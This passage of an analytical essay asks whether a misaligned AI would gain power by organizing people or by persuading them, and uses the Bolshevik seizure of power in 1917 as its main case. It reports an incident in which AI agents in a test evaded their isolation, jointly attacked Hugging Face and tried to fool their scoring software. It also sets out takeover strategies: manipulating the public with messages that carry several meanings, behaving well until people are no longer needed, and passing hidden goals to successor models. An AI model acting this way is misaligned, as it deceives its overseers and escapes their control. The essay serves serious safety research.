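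Devotion is reliable only while followers want what the AI wants, and a misaligned AI might want something that hardly anyone else would want. Writers on AI safety often use the example of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It would struggle to start a paperclip movement, because any rival with a more normal cause would be more appealing. It would have to win devotion to something else, such as economic renewal or its own persona.

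That would work as long as the public cause and the hidden goal required the same actions. When the two diverged, the most sincere followers might be the first to object, much as members of Jemaah Islamiyah did when their leader sent them to Ambon. The AI would then have to monitor its followers again or give them a convincing explanation. Even a loyal movement would need someone to assign and schedule its work.

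### Softening the opposition

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize physical infrastructure. It runs in a few large data centres and would lose much of its ability if it moved elsewhere. If it tried to build a drone factory, people would notice and shut it down. The AI therefore tries to get as many people as possible to not want it shut down, and pursues its real goals only later.

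The case begins with people who readily adopt new and extreme beliefs. The revised version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* puts them at perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public. It supports this figure only with a general appeal to history, so the figure is closer to a guess than an estimate.

Critics could easily discredit a movement made up only of fanatics, so the AI gives its message several meanings. Believers get something like a religion. Moderates can read the religious language as a metaphor for a successful economic partnership between humans and AI. The most cynical conclude that the AI will win anyway, so they had better join it. Those who see through the simpler versions have reasons not to correct the people who believe them. Institutions start to serve the movement or profit from it, and wealthier people follow out of conviction or self-interest. By then, an attack on the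 AI would also be an attack on the values of a large part of the public.

Building sympathy for the AI is a better case for persuasion than capturing a few leaders, because each new sympathizer adds a little to the political risk of a shutdown, even if she never does a job for the AI. But sympathy may act too slowly. Public opinion can stop a parliament from passing a law over several months, but a government that feared an immediate attack could cut the power to a data centre in an afternoon. Preventing that would take people ready to act at once, which would require some organization.

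The post expresses great uncertainty about the scenario and lists several objections. The scenario requires a long period in which AIs are very persuasive but still too weak to take power directly, and it requires one AI to be far ahead, since otherwise a competitor might take a quicker route to power. The earlier version scored 2025 conditions at only 2 out of 10 on the second requirement. On the risk of the AI being caught, the post suggests that people watch for open threats more closely than for gradual changes in opinion, and that a company might tolerate manipulation if it kept customers engaged.

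### How persuasive an AI could become

All these arguments would be weaker if superhuman persuasion came late. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* pointed out that persuading others has long affected how many children people have, so evolution has probably made humans good at it. Our ancestors didn't depend on advanced mathematics in the same way, so AI might surpass humans in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that evolution would also have favoured people who resisted manipulation, so few easy tricks should be left for strangers to use.

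The timing part of this objection now looks weaker. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. That is still far from winning over a head of government or keeping someone's loyalty for years.

*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that time matters more than clever wording. Political messages usually have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, but most political messages are brief and impersonal. A spouse or close friend has years of conversation, and an AI companion or assistant could have that kind of time with millions of people. Training one to persuade might also be affordable. By the post's arithmetic, $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for about 30 million ten-minute conversations. The resulting data would mostly show what people said just afterwards,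 which may differ from what they later did.

Small improvements in persuasion could also matter, even if no single conversation changed someone's life. If each round of sharing carried one idea to 10% more people than its rival, the idea would have about ten times as many followers after 24 rounds, provided neither ran out of new people to reach. Groups could also use persuasive AI to make their own members more committed and harder for outsiders to win back. The advantage would shrink if rival groups had equally good tools.

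A reply to this gradual version is that an AI's skill at persuasion matters only relative to its other abilities. Education makes people better at arguing, but few would call it a threat, because it improves many other abilities at the same time. An AI that became superhuman at persuasion, research and strategy at once might have better ways to gain power than changing minds.

Persuasion would matter most if AI became highly persuasive before it could plan a takeover. *Risks from AI persuasion* considers this possible because a system can learn to persuade in conversations lasting minutes or hours, while planning a takeover requires it to think months ahead. The post defines strong persuasion as an AI having a 50% chance of becoming a person's most trusted source, even if the person has been warned that it may lie. It gave a 15% chance that this would be possible at least a year before long-range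 planning, and 30% each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, though it called these numbers "very made-up".

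## The case that neither would be decisive

Organizing people and persuading them are both ways of getting human help, so neither would matter much to an AI that could manage without it. Some researchers expect that any AI capable of takeover could do so. Machines might do the work, the AI's technical skill might be enough to win, or people might already have given AI the authority it needed.

### Replacing human supporters

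In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that even AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together and had greater numbers and resources.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examines how people could use AI to seize power. It argues that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle, because that person could order them to seize power without winning anyone over. Strikes would do little good afterwards if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

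Mosca thought every ruler depends on a group to enforce his rules. If Forethought is right, the enforcers could be machines, and the ruler would no longer have to keep any people on his side.

A coup might not require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But if the rest of the army were still human, the plotters would have to frighten, confuse or win over those soldiers. Partial automation would therefore reduce the need to influence people but not remove it.

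The argument also assumes a great deal of technical progress, especially in robotics. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would need further breakthroughs to do everything a soldier or labourer does.

Forethought's researchers think these scenarios largely carry over to AI takeover, except that the AI systems would serve their own goals instead of a human ruler. A human coup could even turn into an AI takeover if the would-be ruler relied on AI systems that only seemed loyal, and then lost power to them.

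The comparison is weaker at the start. A president can press the army to buy robots that obey him, but a misaligned AI holds no office. People have to put it in charge of weapons before it can use them. They might do so for their own reasons, such as fear of a rival country. Otherwise the AI would have to persuade someone to do it, which makes persuasion important again.

A misaligned AI might be able to gain power without persuading or directing anyone. In one Forethought scenario, a chief executive orders his company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems are running military equipment. A misaligned AI that did most of a company's research could perhaps pass on its own goals in the same way, though it would need testers to miss what it had done and an army to buy the resulting systems.

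### Winning by technical advantage

A large enough lead in hacking or weapons design might also make human supporters unnecessary. Forethought considers a small group that takes control of a state's autonomous weapons by hacking, or that has AI develop new weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm. Hacking would work only if armies had already deployed many autonomous weapons.

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century are a more natural precedent than the Bolsheviks for people who think technical advantage would be decisive. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small forces that defeated much larger opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had taken the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled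 through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

The invaders had better ships, armour and guns, but Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had practised on earlier conquests and their opponents had no such experience. By analogy, an AI might need only a moderate lead in technology and cunning, not the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

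But these conquests depended on local people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Many of the allies already resented Aztec rule. Under the definitions used here, Cortés used organization to turn that resentment into an army and persuasion to convince the allies that he could win. The AI equivalent Kokotajlo suggests is a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. Those advisers would have won by gaining human allies, so the precedent gives little support to the view that allies don't matter.

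Disease and civil war may also explain some of the success. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the fighting, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a war between two brothers for the throne. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, first answered critics by limiting the lesson to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's case best supports dropping it, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But his task was easier, because he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires.

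AI agents have already attacked an organization together without human recruits. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

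The agents used something much like tasking. One agent assigned work to many others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator. Some agents also used persuasion, acting as recruiters who pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. But most agents needed little pressing, and over 90% of the 533 already in contact before the attack quickly joined it, although agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

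Their organization had obvious faults. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into open conflict. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" but added that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

The incident makes it more plausible that an AI could build a disciplined core out of other AIs, which was left uncertain in the case for organization. Many of the agents cooperated, and some made sacrifices, even though they came from more than one model and had different tasks. But most also shared the goal of finding a way to fool the software that scored the test, and agents with conflicting goals might cooperate less.

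The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents weren't trying to gain power, and METR found that they never reached their goal during the period it studied. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring software didn't perform, so their work didn't raise their scores. The incident also doesn't show that an AI could organize people, who, unlike the agents, want pay, need sleep and may report it to the police.

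### Handing over authority

AI could also gain power that nobody set out to seize. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would push people to give up authority bit by bit. Suppose one bank has an employee approve every loan, which takes two days, while its rival lets an AI decide in a minute. The first bank loses customers until it stops requiring the employee's approval. Armies and governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

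Kulveit and colleagues think people control their institutions partly by voting and spending, but also because the institutions need them. Governments have had good reason to educate their citizens and give them rights, since they needed taxpayers and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI might be similar.

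Attempts to fix the problem could move it elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

This process involves some persuasion. Companies that profit from automation would lobby and advertise for more of it, and people who became attached to AI companions might defend them. But no AI would have to plan any of it or be unusually persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

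For that reason, much of the scenario falls outside the question of how a misaligned AI would take over, but a misaligned AI could take advantage of the result. If a government already let AI draft its laws, run its police and allocate its budget, most of the hard work of taking power would already be done for a misaligned AI that had behaved well until then.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar accounts for assuming that AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost power. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and data centres need investors and a fairly stable society, and society might not stay stable if millions of people lost their incomes. One answer is that the loss of power could be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which the economy booms and people grow richer while having less say in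 running it, but this answers the objection only if people do share in the wealth.

### How long people would be needed

The simplest reply to all three arguments is that machines still need people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing all human workers from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. In Mohseni's model, that puts θ at about 0.

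Cotra proposes three milestones to track how this changes. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little, and "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse. Cotra expects that once AI reached supremacy in making chips, power plants and everything else it runs on, every country would rely on a fully automated military and takeover would be "trivial".

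People disagree about how soon that could happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Cotra thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI could sustain itself and keep growing if everyone died. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

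Cotra and Lee disagreed mainly about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their hands are too clumsy and their parts wear out too soon. He recalled a small delivery robot that seemed about to spread everywhere but still hadn't six years later.

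Even if robot production grew quickly from a small start, it would take years to reach a large scale. Starting at 10,000 robots a year, production would take a little over 13 years to reach 100 million a year if it doubled annually, and under seven if it doubled every six months. The robots would also have to be durable, because high output would be of little use if each one broke down after a week.

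A lack of knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee pointed out that chip factories rely on workers' unwritten knowledge of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

But an AI might not have to wait for all this, because it could take over while it still depended on people. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested that it might manipulate or coerce some of them into making it self-sufficient.

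Cotra and Lee discussed how such a period might look, with untrained people wearing cameras and earpieces and an AI telling them what to do. Lee thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but he doubted that people would put up with it and hoped they wouldn't. An AI in that position would need to be very good at assigning tasks and monitoring people. It would also need to get them to comply, through persuasion, payment or force.

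As long as AI depends on people, people can stop it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end the tests and lock away the main model involved. But according to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were passing messages, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. A monitoring alert led to a wider investigation only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. People could have stopped the agents at any point, but they failed to share what they knew.

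### When the choice still matters

A patient AI might gain power without organizing people or persuading them to help it. If companies and armies were going to automate anyway, it could behave well until it no longer needed anyone, and its skill with people would matter only for keeping their trust. Waiting would be risky, though, because the AI's developers might discover its real goals or replace it with a newer model that had different ones.

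The choice between organizing people and persuading them matters most for an AI that acts early, while it still needs people for work it can't automate or access it can't steal. It also matters more if those people could refuse to help or shut the AI down. If a few hundred robots and a lead in hacking were enough to seize and keep power, neither ability would make much difference.

If people did matter, the number an AI needed would affect whether organizing or persuading them counted for more. Cotra suggested that a thousand workers with earpieces might sustain a population of AIs if robots did nearly everything else. Lee guessed tens of millions, because somebody has to be there when a machine fails in a Chilean mine or a cable breaks on a telephone pole. An AI that needed only a thousand people could look for a thousand devoted followers. If it needed tens of millions, spread over many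 countries and trades, organizing them would be an enormous job even if all of them were willing.

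## Why the Bolsheviks won in 1917

The argument for organization relies heavily on the Bolshevik victory of October 1917. The party lost a national election a few weeks later, yet it ruled for more than seventy years. People usually credit its small, disciplined membership, but it might also have won because it was strong in the places that mattered or better at persuading the people who mattered. A large, quarrelsome party could have had either advantage.

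### From February to September

Three socialist parties competed for the support of workers, soldiers and peasants. The Socialist Revolutionaries, or SRs, were strongest among the peasants, who made up most of the population, and promised to give them the landowners' land. The Mensheviks and the Bolsheviks were rival Marxist parties that had once been one party.

In February, soldiers in Petrograd, then the capital, joined a popular revolt and the tsar fell. (Dates here follow Russia's calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one.) A Provisional Government took over until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly to decide how Russia should be run. Workers and soldiers also elected a council, the Petrograd Soviet, which the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) and Mensheviks led at first.

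The Soviet soon had more authority over the army than the government did. It told soldiers to elect committees, put the committees in charge of weapons, and said that its own orders came first. Under pressure from the Soviet, the government promised not to disarm or move the troops who had joined the revolution. Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* estimates that 215,000 to 300,000 soldiers were in and around the city. The police had collapsed, so the government needed these soldiers to keep order but couldn't rely on them to obey.

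That spring, leading SRs and Mensheviks joined the government, which kept Russia in the First World War and launched an offensive in June. On 3 July a machine-gun regiment with orders to send men to the front started a rising to make the Soviet take power. Members of the Bolshevik Military Organization, the party's branch for soldiers, helped organize it. Lenin had been warning for weeks that a rising would be premature, and the party's Central Committee only late and reluctantly agreed to lead this one.

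At the height of the rising, almost no troops would defend the government. Then news came that loyal units were on their way from the front, and documents emerged that seemed to show Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral now helped the government, and the rising failed. The authorities arrested many Bolsheviks but never tried any of them, and the leaders of the Military Organization escaped arrest.

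In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, tried to set up a military dictatorship. To stop him, the government and the Soviet had to release Bolshevik prisoners and let the party's supporters have weapons. Soldiers also knew that the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, had earlier negotiated with Kornilov about restoring the death penalty and the officers' authority, and they lost whatever trust they had in Kerensky. Within weeks the Bolsheviks won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

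### How the party took Petrograd

In mid-September Lenin, who was hiding in Finland, sent the Central Committee letters demanding that it seize power immediately, but it took no action. One member, Nikolai Bukharin, later claimed that it had voted to burn the letters, though the published minutes record a decision to keep one copy of each. On 10 October the committee voted for an armed rising in principle, but eight days later the party was not much closer to starting one.

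Kerensky then gave the Bolsheviks a better opportunity. On 9 October several units of the Petrograd garrison received orders to prepare to leave for the front. The official reason was that the Germans might attack the city, but Rabinowitch thinks Kerensky mainly wanted to get rid of unruly soldiers. Most of the soldiers thought so too, and the garrison declared that it had no confidence in the government.

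A Menshevik proposed that the Soviet set up a committee to plan the city's defence in a way the soldiers would accept. Under Bolshevik control, the committee became the Military Revolutionary Committee, which directed the seizure of power. It had about 66 members, including anarchists and Left SRs, the SRs who sided with the Bolsheviks. The Bolsheviks chose a young Left SR as its first chairman so that the committee wouldn't look like a party body, but Leon Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organization ran it.

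From 20 October the committee sent its own commissars to the main regiments and arms depots to replace the government's, and almost all the troops welcomed them. The next day it demanded the right to approve every order to the garrison. When the district commander refused, the committee got nearly every unit to agree that orders without the committee's signature were invalid. By 23 October it controlled both the garrison and the supply of weapons.

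Kerensky responded on the 24th by closing two Bolshevik newspapers. Over the next day, soldiers, sailors and armed workers reopened them and seized the telephone exchange, the state bank, the railway stations and the main bridges. On the evening of the 25th they stormed the Winter Palace and arrested the ministers. The government had lost control of the garrison to the committee before anyone fired a shot. Trotsky later said that this had settled at least three-quarters of the outcome, and Rabinowitch thinks he was about right.

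The committee was good at organizing. It replaced the people who gave orders, set up a check on every order, and used a conference of soldiers' delegates to coordinate the regiments. But it could do all this only because the soldiers were willing to accept its commissars.

### Members and votes

In the summer of 1917 Yakov Sverdlov, a senior party organizer, reported that membership had risen from 80,000 in April to 200,000. According to his figures, which the documentary archive Project 1917 reproduces, about 41,000 members were in Petrograd and about 50,000 were in and around Moscow, so nearly half the party was in or near the two largest cities.

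The counts are uncertain. Sverdlov had a reason to make the party look strong, but he also said his figures left out several organizations near Moscow. History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?*, a popular account, gives the party 240,000 members that summer and the SRs a million. On either figure the Bolsheviks were much smaller than the SRs, but a party of 200,000 was not a small group of conspirators.

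The election to the Constituent Assembly began on 12 November, less than three weeks after the takeover. Nobody published official national results, so historians have had to reconstruct them. According to the Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began*, estimates range from 39.5% to 45.5% for the SRs, from 22.5% to 25% for the Bolsheviks and from 1.8% to 3.2% for the Mensheviks. A history quoted by WWI Today gives the Bolsheviks 9.8 million of 41.7 million votes, or about 23.5%. By then, the Bolsheviks had far more support than the Mensheviks and trailed only the SRs.

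The Bolsheviks did much better in the big cities. According to the Presidential Library, they won 45% of the vote in Petrograd, where the SRs won 16%, and 56% in Moscow, where the SRs won 25%. The history on WWI Today puts the Bolsheviks below half in both cities, so the 56% may include the province around Moscow. The same history puts them below half in the armed forces as a whole, but they won majorities in some garrisons. In Astrakhan, near the Caspian Sea, they won 27.5% of the vote in the town and 53.4% in its garrison.

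The economists Markevich and Castaneda Dower (2020), in *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution*, compared election results from more than 450 districts. In the average district, about 14% of eligible adults voted Bolshevik. The share was about four percentage points higher in districts with a garrison, after they adjusted for region and several other local conditions. They think the soldiers' own votes could not explain the whole difference, so civilians living nearby may also have become more likely to vote Bolshevik. Support was also higher closer to Petrograd.

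Historians generally consider the Constituent Assembly election fairly free and fair. The Bolsheviks had let it go ahead because they hoped to win a majority together with the Left SRs. When they didn't, Lenin published nineteen theses explaining why the result wouldn't bind them. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Constituent Assembly*, he argued that voters had been unable to choose between SRs who supported the October takeover and SRs who opposed it. The complaint was reasonable, because the SRs had drawn up their candidate lists before they split, but separate lists couldn't have turned the Bolsheviks' quarter of the vote into a majority. The Bolsheviks delayed the Assembly's opening for as long as they could. When it met in early January 1918, it refused to endorse their government, and they shut it down after a single session.

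### The case for discipline

Many Western historians have seen the October Revolution as a military coup with little popular support. In this view, a small, united and secretive party carried out the coup under Lenin's control and with German money. Richard Pipes is probably its best-known defender, and Selznick's account of the combat party also treats the Bolsheviks as a disciplined elite. Rabinowitch summarizes the coup view in *How the Bolsheviks Won* (Jacobin, 2017), then rejects it.

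The Bolsheviks' victory in 1917 would be good evidence for the power of organization if the party had still worked the way Lenin proposed in 1902. *Lenin and the Party* describes how he called for a small, secret organization of professional revolutionaries, and dismissed internal democracy as a "useless and harmful toy" while the tsar's police were hunting its members.

Some events of 1917 also fit the organizational explanation. All the major parties set up branches for soldiers, but only the Bolshevik one seems to have been really active in the Petrograd garrison, where it formed cells in battalions and even companies. It recovered quickly from the arrests in July and soon relaunched its newspaper under a new name. Even Rabinowitch, in a passage quoted in Resolute Reader's *Alexander Rabinowitch* (2025), says that the Bolsheviks were more united than any of their major rivals and that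 this was a key reason for their effectiveness.

### How disciplined the party was

The Bolsheviks could have been more united than their rivals without being very united. According to Resolute Reader, a left-wing book blog, Rabinowitch began his research expecting to find a would-be dictator in Lenin, but found a party whose members often argued. He concluded that the party's famous discipline was "vastly exaggerated".

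The membership figures make it hard to believe that the party was strictly disciplined. If Sverdlov's totals are right, at least 120,000 of the 200,000 members had joined since April, so the party can't have consisted mainly of trained professional revolutionaries.

The Bolshevik leaders didn't simply obey Lenin, and that may have saved them. When he demanded an immediate uprising in September, the Kornilov affair had only just begun to win the garrison over to their side, and Rabinowitch thinks an attempt then might have been disastrous. Stalin later reported that Lenin had admitted as much.

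The dispute over the October rising was even more open. Two of the party's best-known leaders, Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, voted against it on 10 October. They then campaigned against the decision, sending local party organizations a memorandum of their objections. On 18 October Kamenev all but revealed the plan in a newspaper run by the novelist Maxim Gorky. Lenin demanded that the party expel both men, but it didn't expel either of them.

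Such a leak would have ended most conspiracies, but the Bolsheviks survived it because the government had hardly any troops to send against them. The terrorist groups Shapiro studied needed secrecy because the police could arrest them, but by late October the Bolsheviks were in much less danger of arrest than the government's ministers were.

The party was also badly prepared. At a meeting on 15 October, only eight of nineteen district representatives said people in their areas were ready to fight. Six were unsure, and five said people didn't want to come out. Vladimir Nevskii of the Military Organization warned that technical preparations hadn't begun. Rabinowitch writes that the party's disarray was "hardly distinguishable from that of its opponents".

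Formal rules don't explain the result either. When the party split in 1903, one dispute was over who could be a member, and Lenin wanted a stricter rule than his opponents did. But according to *Lenin and the Party*, a Menshevik-dominated congress adopted his version in 1906. Both groups had therefore accepted the same strict rule, yet they ended up with very different shares of power.

Robert Service's *The Bolshevik Party in Revolution* (1979) also describes a loosely run party in 1917, with local committees that often acted independently. Service and Rabinowitch disagree with Pipes more about the party than about what happened on 25 October. Even if a few thousand armed people carried out the final stage, they depended on a much larger movement that nobody fully controlled.

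Rabinowitch also argues that the party's openness helped it win. In *Year One in Petrograd*, a review of Rabinowitch's work, the historian Smith calls this claim more contentious than the finding that workers and soldiers supported the takeover. *Pursuing an Elusive Freedom*, another review, objects that a party can be far from totalitarian and still succeed for other reasons. The objection is fair, because evidence that the Bolsheviks lacked strict discipline doesn't show that this helped them win.

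Some evidence suggests that openness helped, though. Local organizers could tell the leaders that people weren't ready to fight, and several leaders concluded that the party should wait for a good pretext and act in the Soviet's name. That turned out to be a better plan than Lenin's, which was to rise immediately. In a party where nobody dared to bring bad news, the leaders might have tried Lenin's plan and failed.

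### Winning over the soldiers

The Bolsheviks worked harder than any other party to persuade soldiers. In April their Military Organization started a newspaper for soldiers, *Soldatskaia pravda* ("Soldiers' Truth"), which soon had a print run of 50,000, half for the Petrograd garrison and half for the front. It was simpler and more direct than the party's main newspaper, and soldiers wrote many of the articles, which covered the hardships of army life as well as politics. The Military Organization also ran a soldiers' club and held rallies that drew thousands.

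The party had tried something similar with workers before the war. Molyneux's *Marxism and the Party*, which is sympathetic to Lenin, reports that the Bolshevik newspaper *Pravda* published 11,000 letters and other contributions from workers in one year. In the first months of 1914, 2,873 groups gave it money, compared with 671 that supported Menshevik papers. By 1917 the Bolsheviks knew how to make a newspaper that people felt was partly their own. The groups that collected money for *Pravda* were also a kind of organization, much as Lenin had hoped when he compared a newspaper to scaffolding.

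The party promised immediate peace, land for the peasants, bread, and "All Power to the Soviets". The last slogan was especially useful because soldiers trusted the Soviet more than they trusted the Bolsheviks. In mid-October one local organizer reported that people in his district would come out against the government if the Soviet asked them to, but few would for the party.

The slogan also hid a disagreement about who would govern. Rabinowitch writes in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* that the party's goals had strong support "as the masses understood them". Most soldiers thought they were supporting a government of several socialist parties, but Lenin was willing to govern without the others. The Bolsheviks persuaded the soldiers partly by leaving this difference unclear.

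It is debatable whether this was persuasion, since soldiers already wanted to avoid dying at the front. The party mostly tried to change their beliefs about who was on their side, rather than what they wanted. In October its newspapers argued that the order to leave Petrograd was a second Kornilov plot, and that soldiers who had trusted SR and Menshevik assurances in August had nearly lost the revolution. Soldiers needed little proof of this after the Kornilov affair.

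The difference between July and October suggests that these beliefs mattered. In July several famous regiments, including the Volynskii and Preobrazhenskii Guards, ignored Bolshevik appeals to go into the streets. By October almost all the major regiments that had refused had pledged support to the Soviet. The party's tactics were also more careful in October, so better organization was part of the change. But even a carefully planned rising in July would have had to face those regiments.

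The government's recovery in July also shows how quickly opinion in the barracks could change the balance of force. Neutral regiments turned against the uprising soon after they heard that Lenin might be a German agent. News of the approaching troops probably mattered too, since soldiers prefer to be on the winning side. Nobody can say which of the two reports had more effect.

The election gives a rough idea of how much the party gained from its promises. The day after the takeover, it began seeking peace and gave the landowners' land to the peasants, a policy it had borrowed from the SRs. Markevich and Castaneda Dower estimate that Bolshevik support in the average district would have been about 18% lower if there had been no private land to hand out, and 21% lower without nearby garrisons and military hospitals, their measure of the war's local effect. With neither, the party's share of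 eligible adults would have fallen from about 14% to under 9%. The estimates depend on comparisons between districts that may have differed in other ways. They also describe November, when the party was already in office and had put its promises into a decree.

Markevich and Castaneda Dower also tested whether big factories had helped the party, since workers who share a building should be easier to organize. They found no sign that industrial workers were more likely to vote Bolshevik in provinces with larger factories. This is only weak evidence against organization as an explanation, because voting is an additive task. Big factories may still have made it easier to call a strike or form an armed workers' unit.

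### The war and the rivals' mistakes

Without the war, perhaps none of this would have mattered. Markevich and Castaneda Dower quote a later line of Service's: "No First World War, no October Revolution." The war had killed much of the trained peacetime army and filled the garrison with reluctant recruits, many of whom had already served at the front. By October the government had almost no dependable troops in Petrograd, and its control of troops in the provinces and at the front was collapsing too. Rabinowitch doubts that the Bolsheviks would have won if even a few disciplined, well-armed units had opposed them.

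Keeping the garrison out of the fight was harder than it looks. Suppose there were twenty regiments in the area and any one of them could have saved the government. If each had a 95% chance of staying out, and they decided independently, the chance that all twenty would stay out was only about 36%. But they didn't decide independently, because the order to leave for the front gave the whole garrison the same reason to abandon Kerensky. That one mistake by the government helped the Bolsheviks more than a separate campaign in each barracks could have.

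The SRs and Mensheviks made the Bolsheviks' victory easier still by staying in the government. The Mensheviks had reason to stay because, as Molyneux explains, they had come to believe after 1905 that the middle class had to lead Russia's first revolution and that socialists should avoid frightening it. In 1917 staying meant sharing responsibility with liberal ministers for an unpopular war. The Bolsheviks were the only major party that hadn't supported the war. The SRs had the most popular land policy in the country, but the peasants were still waiting for it while the party was in office.

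The government also postponed the election, which it had first planned for September by the Western calendar. An earlier vote would probably have given the SRs a mandate before the Bolsheviks were ready to act. An elected SR government might not have survived, since it would still have had to deal with the war, but the Bolsheviks would have found it harder to present an attack on it as a defence of the revolution.

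In a 1920 article that Markevich and Castaneda Dower summarize, Lenin explained how a party with a quarter of the vote had been able to win the civil war. He pointed to its support among industrial workers and in the army, and to its strength in the two capitals and other towns. The same strengths had helped the Bolsheviks in October 1917, when their rivals' peasant supporters were too far from the capital to protect the government there.

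### Keeping power

Discipline became much more important after the takeover. In October the Bolsheviks mainly needed the garrison not to defend Kerensky, and soldiers who wanted to stay alive were willing to stay out of the fighting. In the civil war the Bolsheviks needed people to fight, and sailors and armed workers were far more reliable than the garrison.

*The Bolsheviks Survive* (Rabinowitch, 2026) traces the beginnings of one-party rule to the methods the party used after October 1917 to govern Petrograd, find food and defeat its enemies. Service also places most of the party's tightening after October. Historians who assume that the party was already like this in 1917 therefore risk treating a result of its victory as the cause.

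This fits Huntington's view that Leninist organization was better at holding power than at winning it. The closing of the Constituent Assembly is an early example. The Bolsheviks had failed to persuade most voters, but they no longer needed to, because they held the capital and had enough armed supporters there to shut the Assembly down. They couldn't have done that in February, however disciplined they were.

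### What is left of the disciplined minority

Of the claims that the Bolsheviks were small, disciplined and better placed than their rivals, the last is the most accurate. The party was strong in Petrograd, in the factories and among the soldiers who could decide whether the government survived. It was small only compared with the SRs. It was disciplined only compared with rivals who were even more divided, and that description fits the years after October much better than October itself.

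The Bolsheviks were in a position to take power largely because of persuasion, helped greatly by the war and by their opponents. Had they appealed to soldiers no better than the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) did, some regiments might have defended the government, leaving the Bolsheviks' commissars little to take over. Had they appealed to soldiers just as well but organized no better than their rivals, Kerensky would probably still have fallen. Power might then have passed to the Congress of Soviets, a national meeting of delegates that opened on 25 October, and to the coalition of socialist parties that most soldiers wanted. On this reading, the old government fell more because of persuasion than organization, but the Bolsheviks were the ones to replace it mainly because they were better organized.

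That second part matters, because an AI would gain nothing from helping to topple a government if somebody else then took power. But it differs from the claim that 1917 is usually used to illustrate, that a few willing people can beat a more popular party if they are unusually well organized. The Bolsheviks instead won by finding out what a large and badly placed army already wanted, convincing it that only they would deliver it, and shelving their own plans for the land until they were strong enough to do without the peasants' goodwill. A misaligned AI could make similar promises whatever its real goal was, but it would still need an equivalent of the Petrograd garrison, a group that could decide the outcome and had good reason to abandon the people in charge.

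## Organization and rhetoric in other bids for power

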